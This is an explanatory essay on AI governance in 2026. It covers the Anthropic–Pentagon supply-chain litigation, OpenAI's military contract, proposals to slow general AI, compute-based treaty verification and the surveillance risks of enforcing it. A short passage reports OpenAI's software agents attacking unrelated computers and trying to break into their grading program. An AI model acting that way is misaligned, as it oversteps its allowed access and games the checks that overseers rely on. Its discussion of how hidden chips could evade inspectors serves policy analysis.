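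On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, sided with Anthropic and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) quotes her view that officials seemed to want "to make an example of Anthropic". On 8 April three appeals judges in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war.

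Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. The government had first argued that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a back door after delivery. It later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the First Amendment, and that officials should have let the company respond before they acted. She also noted that right after the ban the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here", which would be odd if the Pentagon feared sabotage.

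On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings differ partly because the statutes differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Court** | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
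| **Ruling** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| **Practical effect** | An injunction blocks this designation and related actions by agencies | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |

Under the broader statute, the majority did not require bad intent. They thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also cited updates that Anthropic could in theory send out, and occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Anthropic had since resolved those refusals. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts.

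The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it had only reacted to the company's refusal of a contract term. Both motives may have been present, since Anthropic refused the term and voiced its criticism at the same time.

The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because they all train their models and send out updates. At the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government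 contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The ruling also creates a problem for training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which is one safeguard against repression. If training that constrains military operations is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could exclude a company for training its model to refuse those orders. The Pentagon would have to argue that the model might also refuse lawful orders by mistake, which would be plausible for any current model.

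On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the full court had not decided whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected that it would, because it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court takes the case.

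Neither court held that Anthropic had to sell Claude for the two uses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose any supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, disagreed with her ruling but also accepted that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business" (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The rulings leave open how far the government can go in punishing a refusal. At present it can keep Claude out of work on Pentagon contracts, but it cannot make contractors stop using Claude for their other customers.

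The Defense Production Act would be a more serious threat, because it could take away a company's right to refuse. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court has ruled on whether he could have used the Act to remove the limits.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits, adds a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, and has better guarantees than Anthropic had. The published wording supports this claim more for surveillance than for weapons.

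The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found no statute specifically about autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy such as Directive 3000.09. How much this restriction forbids therefore depends on policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered the Pentagon in a 2026 memorandum to update that directive within 90 days.

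OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But in the published extracts, the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The date of the directive appears in a separate sentence about testing. Another clause may settle the matter, but based on these extracts, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that new policy applies.

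OpenAI also relies on engineering. It keeps its models in the cloud instead of installing them on drones or other devices, and concludes that they therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. This is a good argument about a drone that has to choose a target after the enemy has jammed its radio link, but a weaker one if the link works. A model in a data centre could then pick out 300 targets and send them to 300 drones, which would need only simple software to reach them. In that case, the safeguards would be the contract and OpenAI's own filters.

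The limits on surveillance are clearer. After heavy criticism of the first version, OpenAI announced new terms on 2 March. They bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data it has bought. This answers Amodei's main complaint about existing law. The word "intentionally" still leaves some room, because an analyst who asks for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect may receive thousands of American names without intending to monitor Americans. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's shifting explanations that week raised further doubts about how readily it would do what the government wanted. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

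OpenAI may also be better able to enforce its limits. Anthropic's were only promises in a contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. OpenAI runs its own filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. If they discover a breach, OpenAI can end the contract, but it would have to be willing to risk the same punishment the Pentagon gave Anthropic.

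Other suppliers seem to have agreed to terms with less public argument. Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a contract on similar terms. The contract reportedly included wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto lawful operations.

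### How fast the Pentagon could replace Claude

The Pentagon found another supplier within a day, but it took much longer to stop using Claude. It cancelled its contracts but required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the ban. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

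It is unclear what the change cost the Pentagon. The next change will probably be quicker, because in his January memo Hegseth also told programme managers to buy AI systems with easily replaceable parts. In a statement in Levin's *AI AND THE DOD*, the Pentagon likewise promises to avoid depending on any one AI company.

The Pentagon obtained general models from OpenAI that could replace Claude for planning and analysis, but the terms still restrict the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. If the Pentagon later wants those uses, it can ask several companies and needs only one to agree. Suppose five companies have good enough models, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If seeing Anthropic punished lowers each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 3%.

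The companies' decisions aren't really independent, however, and this could help. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. If engineers could easily move between companies, and would leave any company that gave up the two limits, every company would have a reason to keep the limits. Even then, a government could download an open model and run it on its own computers, although that model might be less capable.

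Refusal was expensive for Anthropic, but the company survived. It told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Yet when it sold shares to the public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, according to the figure in the CNBC interview. A company with many commercial customers can afford to lose the Pentagon, unlike a start-up that sells targeting software only to armies. Anthropic's new shareholders may also be less willing than its founders to give up business to keep a limit.

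### Who should set the limits?

The best objection to company limits is that they let people whom nobody elected decide how a country defends itself. An army might build its plans for defending an ally around one company's AI, and a week before an expected invasion, the company's directors might decide that the operation would break their rules. They might sincerely think so, or they might be worried about their sales in the invader's country. Soldiers could die as a result, and voters could not remove the directors. Thayer similarly says Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The objection holds even if Anthropic's limits are wise, because another company's may not be.

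Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier without disrupting operations. Anthropic had also stated its two limits before the Pentagon signed. So the objection is strong against a company that could switch off an army's software in the middle of a war, but weaker against one that declines in advance to sell for a stated purpose, since the army can plan around that.

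It is weaker still for surveillance at home. An elected government has the right to decide how to fight because voters can replace it, but that becomes harder if it can profile everyone who organises against it. Congress also never chose to let agencies combine bought data into profiles of the whole population. The practice is lawful mainly because Congress has not prohibited it.

Many people on both sides could therefore accept legislation. If Congress banned the two uses, elected representatives would have set the rule. It would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not get around it by changing companies. Hegseth would not need to change his contracts, because "any lawful use" would no longer include what Congress had banned.

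So far, the president has acted more than Congress has. A June 2026 memorandum bars the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This ban adds little protection against surveillance that is already lawful, and a president can withdraw it. Under the same memorandum, the government may end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

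Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. The bill would prohibit the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Another Senate bill covers how the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents. Reporting rules could expose abuse, but they would not forbid either of the uses covered by Slotkin's bill.

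Even a majority might not be enough, because a president who wants to keep these powers can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house. The 2024 bill on bought data got 219 votes in the House, and an override would have needed 279 with the same number of members voting.

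## Can general AI be slowed where weapons could not be banned?

The second camp wants to delay or cap general AI, because perhaps nobody can control how governments use it once it exists. The main objection is that states in Geneva could not agree even to give up autonomous weapons, which would still have left their armies with tanks, missiles and remotely piloted drones. Governments seem unlikely to accept the larger sacrifice of going without general AI, which would mean forgoing better weapons of nearly every kind, new medicines and a good deal of economic growth.

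But governments also care whether they could catch a rival who cheats, how many other countries have to join an agreement, and whether the technology endangers its owner. In these respects, general AI may be easier to limit than armed drones.

### Were autonomous weapons a fair test?

In 2020 FLI published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which called the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing general AI. Both technologies invite arms races and secrecy, and both may behave in ways their users do not expect. FLI thought weapons would be easier to govern because the public disliked them, few companies profited from them, and AI researchers had supported avoiding an arms race in them more than any other principle in a well-known list.

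FLI meant this as a reason to campaign for a treaty. But the CCW has failed to agree on one, and the same reasoning now implies that states will probably fail to slow general AI too, since that is harder than banning autonomous weapons.

In the comments, Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka doubted the comparison. Pace thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful general AI would come from people trying to do science or sell services, and he doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that. He also feared that a weapons treaty would use up governments' and companies' goodwill toward global rules. FLI replied that one agreement usually makes the next one easier, and that it makes sense to prepare for both military and commercial development.

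Habryka objected more broadly that laws have to be fairly simple and hard to evade, and he thought it plausible that no such law would help with autonomous weapons. He believed that most regulation does more harm than good. FLI answered that armies will have some policy on these weapons anyway, so the choice is between policies.

Pace's doubt looks stronger now than in 2020, because companies with millions of ordinary customers lead the field. Habryka's doubt also applies to general AI, but less to limits on chips or arithmetic operations, which inspectors can count, than to a standard like "meaningful human control", which is a matter of judgement.

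The more alike the two problems are, the more the failure in Geneva should lower our expectations of slowing general AI. Suppose we had put the chance that states can agree to slow general AI at 30%. Suppose also that the chance they would have banned autonomous weapons by now was 40% if they can agree to slow general AI, and 10% if they can't. After the failure, the 30% falls to about 22%. If the two problems were so alike that these probabilities were 80% and 5%, it would fall to about 8%.

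The history of the talks supports the smaller drop, because Russia, which did the most to block them, has none of the leading AI companies. But the United States, which has most of those companies, also opposed binding rules.

### Why general AI may be easier to hold back

Someone can build an armed drone from parts on sale to hobbyists, but the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the governments that host these companies cooperated, they could track every new chip or stop production altogether.

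The number of skilled people is also small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter for progress at the frontier. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could therefore cover nearly all of the leading developers, while a ban on armed drones would need agreement from most of the world.

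General AI may also endanger whoever builds it, whereas an army's drones rarely threaten the army itself. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's own software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rivals can cooperate when they face the same extreme danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

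In the earlier arms-race game, building alone was worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual building 1 and lone restraint 0. Suppose each project to build general AI also has a probability x of a disaster that leaves both governments with −10. Building alone is now worth 4(1 − x) − 10x, or 4 − 14x, which is less than 3 if x is above 1/14, about 7%. Each government then prefers to refrain as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If x is above 1/11, about 9%, and the disasters are independent, each should refrain even if the other builds, because the added risk of disaster outweighs the gain from building.

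The argument depends on the probability that governments assign, which may be close to zero. Like Browne's case for a ban on superintelligence, it also fails if engineers learn to control the technology.

### How inspectors would check

Verification by compute relies on the fact that training a large model takes a lot of computing power. The main proposals have roughly these steps.

1. The parties agree on a limit, usually a total number of operations for training one model.
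2. Each party declares its AI chips and puts them in sites that inspectors can visit.
3. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared site.
4. At each site, they check that the chips are doing what their owner says.
5. Intelligence agencies and inspectors look for chips that nobody declared.

Aguirre would prohibit training above 10^27 operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^24, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would also ban research that makes AI more capable and have the United States and China lead the coalition.

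Step 4 is the most technical. Suppose a company declares that it used its 50,000 chips in March to answer customers' questions, when 10,000 of them were training a new model. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to find out. The chips could record their own work, devices on the cables could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on computers they trust. If the results don't match, or the declared work doesn't account for all the electricity used, inspectors would have reason to doubt the declaration.

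The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* raises a good objection about verification. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them, and a data centre training a model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The two do look alike in satellite photographs, but a power meter inside the building makes them much easier to distinguish. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found in tests that power readings usually reveal hidden training within a day, and that disguising it takes far more computing.

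Most of the equipment for technical checks is not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the checks until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower schemes could start sooner. Scher would model them on a US financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off chips when inspectors cannot tell what they are doing, which is crude but reliable.

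Data centres are easier to monitor than drones because a meter can stay in place all year, whereas an army can change a drone's software after the inspectors leave. In the repeated game, restraint lasted only if the players found cheating soon enough, and at a declared data centre they might find it within days.

### What defeats the checks

Undeclared sites have no meters, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and its cooling equipment looks odd on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

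The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three possible limits. It assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without a break, so real training would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Hidden chips | Visible from outside, if nobody disguises the site? | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
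| 10,000 | Usually | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | Almost never | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |

A limit of 10^24 would be harder to enforce than one of 10^27, because inspectors would have to find containers rather than mainly very large sites. But the lower limit is more likely to keep a government from getting AI that could replace its officials.

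Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but about a million might not be. A million chips in one place would draw as much power as a large nuclear reactor, so anyone hiding them would have to spread them over many sites and find a way to train one model across all of them.

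Smuggling adds to the problem. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that governments track the chips themselves rather than rely on finding secret data centres later. Tracking would not cover chips that had disappeared before it began.

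Any fixed limit weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves at the rate in the study that Aguirre cites, training that would take a hidden site with 10,000 chips three years today would take it 12 days five years from now.

The draft agreement's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites a finding that developers needed no more than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. But some of the most valuable methods only show their benefit in large experiments, which inspectors could detect.

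Finally, a limit on training does not remove models that already exist. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, run the model on a few chips, and train it further for a particular job. The draft agreement limits this further training to 10^23 operations, but a container of 100 chips could reach that in 12 days. A police ministry that had already downloaded a good open model would lose very little when a treaty came into force.

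### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP's description of their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the means to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came the same month. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October.

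Amodei called substantial slowing "untenable" in January, but on 12 September he came out in favour of slowing AI development, though not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that work on its risks could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories, "which rarely agree on anything", had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

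President Trump refused. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax", said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the column cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A speed limit could suit companies that are already ahead. That is a reason to examine the rule's details, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

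The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while tightening chip controls to keep China behind. In a paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies should lead in computing power.

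Chip controls can make a slowdown safer for the United States by stopping China from using the time to catch up. But they make China less likely to agree to one, and give it a reason to build chip factories that foreign inspectors will not see. If China succeeds in building them, the concentrated supply chain on which verification depends will no longer exist. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and FLI in which a leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting off its chips does not have that effect. On this view, sharing evidence about incidents like the July attack could do more to slow the laggard than another export ban.

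After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Neither limits AI development. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification with China. This would be worth doing even while both governments refuse to slow down, because verification equipment takes years to develop.

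In October more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. This would leave inspectors less to check at each site. But data centres already hold millions of chips that can train models, so governments would still need to monitor or retire those.

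On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that would block models above certain capabilities unless their safety has improved to match (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI). Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day, so the delay does not seem to have worried investors.

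The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, and Anthropic did not stop completely. But RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from improving AI to making it safe, which could slow it for longer. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed, because he thinks Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence encourages other companies to race.

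Companies can slow themselves down for weeks, as they did several times in 2026. They are unlikely to do it alone for years, since a company that is 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals would lose its lead. A longer delay needs governments, and neither of the two that matter most has agreed to one. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. A serious accident could create that will, and a working inspection system would then be very valuable, but it would be rash to count on an accident doing so.

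### Would a delay reduce repression?

Even a successful delay helps only if people use the time to build safeguards. Suppose AI capable of a dangerous new kind of repression will arrive in year 5, and effective safeguards, such as independent audits of police searches, will arrive in year 10. People would be exposed for five years. A three-year delay would move the AI's arrival to year 8 and cut the exposure to two years.

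But the safeguards may be delayed too. If parliament feels less urgency because the danger seems further off, and passes its law in year 13, people are again exposed for five years. The agreement to delay may also not bind everyone. If a state outside it has the capability in year 6 and sells it to police forces in other countries, people in those countries are exposed for four years.

| Case | Capability arrives | Safeguards arrive | Exposed years |
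|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 |
| Three-year delay | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 |
| Delay, and safeguards slip by three years | Year 8 | Year 13 | 5 |
| Delay, but an unbound state sells from year 6 | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 |

In general, slowing AI shortens the time people are exposed to a capability without safeguards only if it delays the capability more than the safeguards. The safeguards would probably be delayed somewhat, because legislators often act after a scandal and courts usually wait until somebody brings a case. The European Union has already postponed its rules on searching recorded video with face recognition, even though nobody had slowed AI. A government could reduce this risk by making the end of a slowdown depend on the safeguards, for example by agreeing that a pause on training ends only when a law on police use is in force.

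Today's advocates of slowing plan to use the time differently. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would prioritize better operations, training models to behave as intended, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. All four would help prevent an AI from escaping control, but none would stop a police force from using an AI that behaves as intended to read a union's messages. Some could even make the AI more dependable for this purpose. Amodei supports new laws on surveillance, but he has not made the length of the pause depend on them.

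A pause on training also leaves existing models in service. Under the hardwired plan, factories would produce large numbers of chips that run current models very efficiently. Hospitals and schools would benefit, but the chips could also be used to sort a country's private messages, which requires running a model, not training one. A ten-year pause could therefore make surveillance with today's models much cheaper while preventing the development of better models. Holliday suggests that the chips could be limited to approved models, but this would reduce repression only if approval also depended on who was using the model and for what.

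In an established autocracy, safeguards may never arrive however long AI is delayed, but a delay can still postpone the harm. If AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials in year 8 instead of year 5, dissidents have three more years in which the ruler needs people who might refuse his orders. That could matter a great deal if he is old or unpopular. This is the strongest argument for delay as a protection against repression, but it depends on the ruler's suppliers keeping the agreement too.

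### Does enforcement need a surveillance state?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions help people or have mixed effects, but one may be a black ball, which destroys any civilisation that draws it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make with materials found at home. Surviving such an invention might require governments to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagined people wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which would alert the authorities to suspicious behaviour. He recognised that a tyrant could misuse such a system, but thought some dangers might be bad enough to justify it.

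If slowing general AI required anything like this, it would bring about much of the repression it was supposed to prevent. Scher's list of 28 ways to enforce restrictions on AI research shows that this worry is reasonable. It includes software that monitors researchers' computers, secure workplaces that ban phones, lie detectors, search warrants, and undercover agents who offer illegal work to see who accepts. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these for "political repression". For instance, a government that had promised to stop secret AI research could seize a journalist's computers and claim to be looking for a training run.

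Baker and colleagues have a partial answer. They would monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so nobody would need to inspect an ordinary person's laptop. Power meters and similar devices can show what kind of work a data centre is doing without revealing anyone's messages. If a device could also switch chips off, several parties would have to approve its use. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve search warrants. With these limits, enforcement would be more like inspecting nuclear plants than using Bostrom's tags, and most people would never notice it.

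This answer is convincing only while dangerous AI needs many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, inspectors who began with the first group would have to monitor the second within five years, and soon afterwards inspect offices and homes. A short halt could therefore be enforced with little intrusion, but a halt of several decades might not be, unless the ban on research also kept the number of chips needed from falling.
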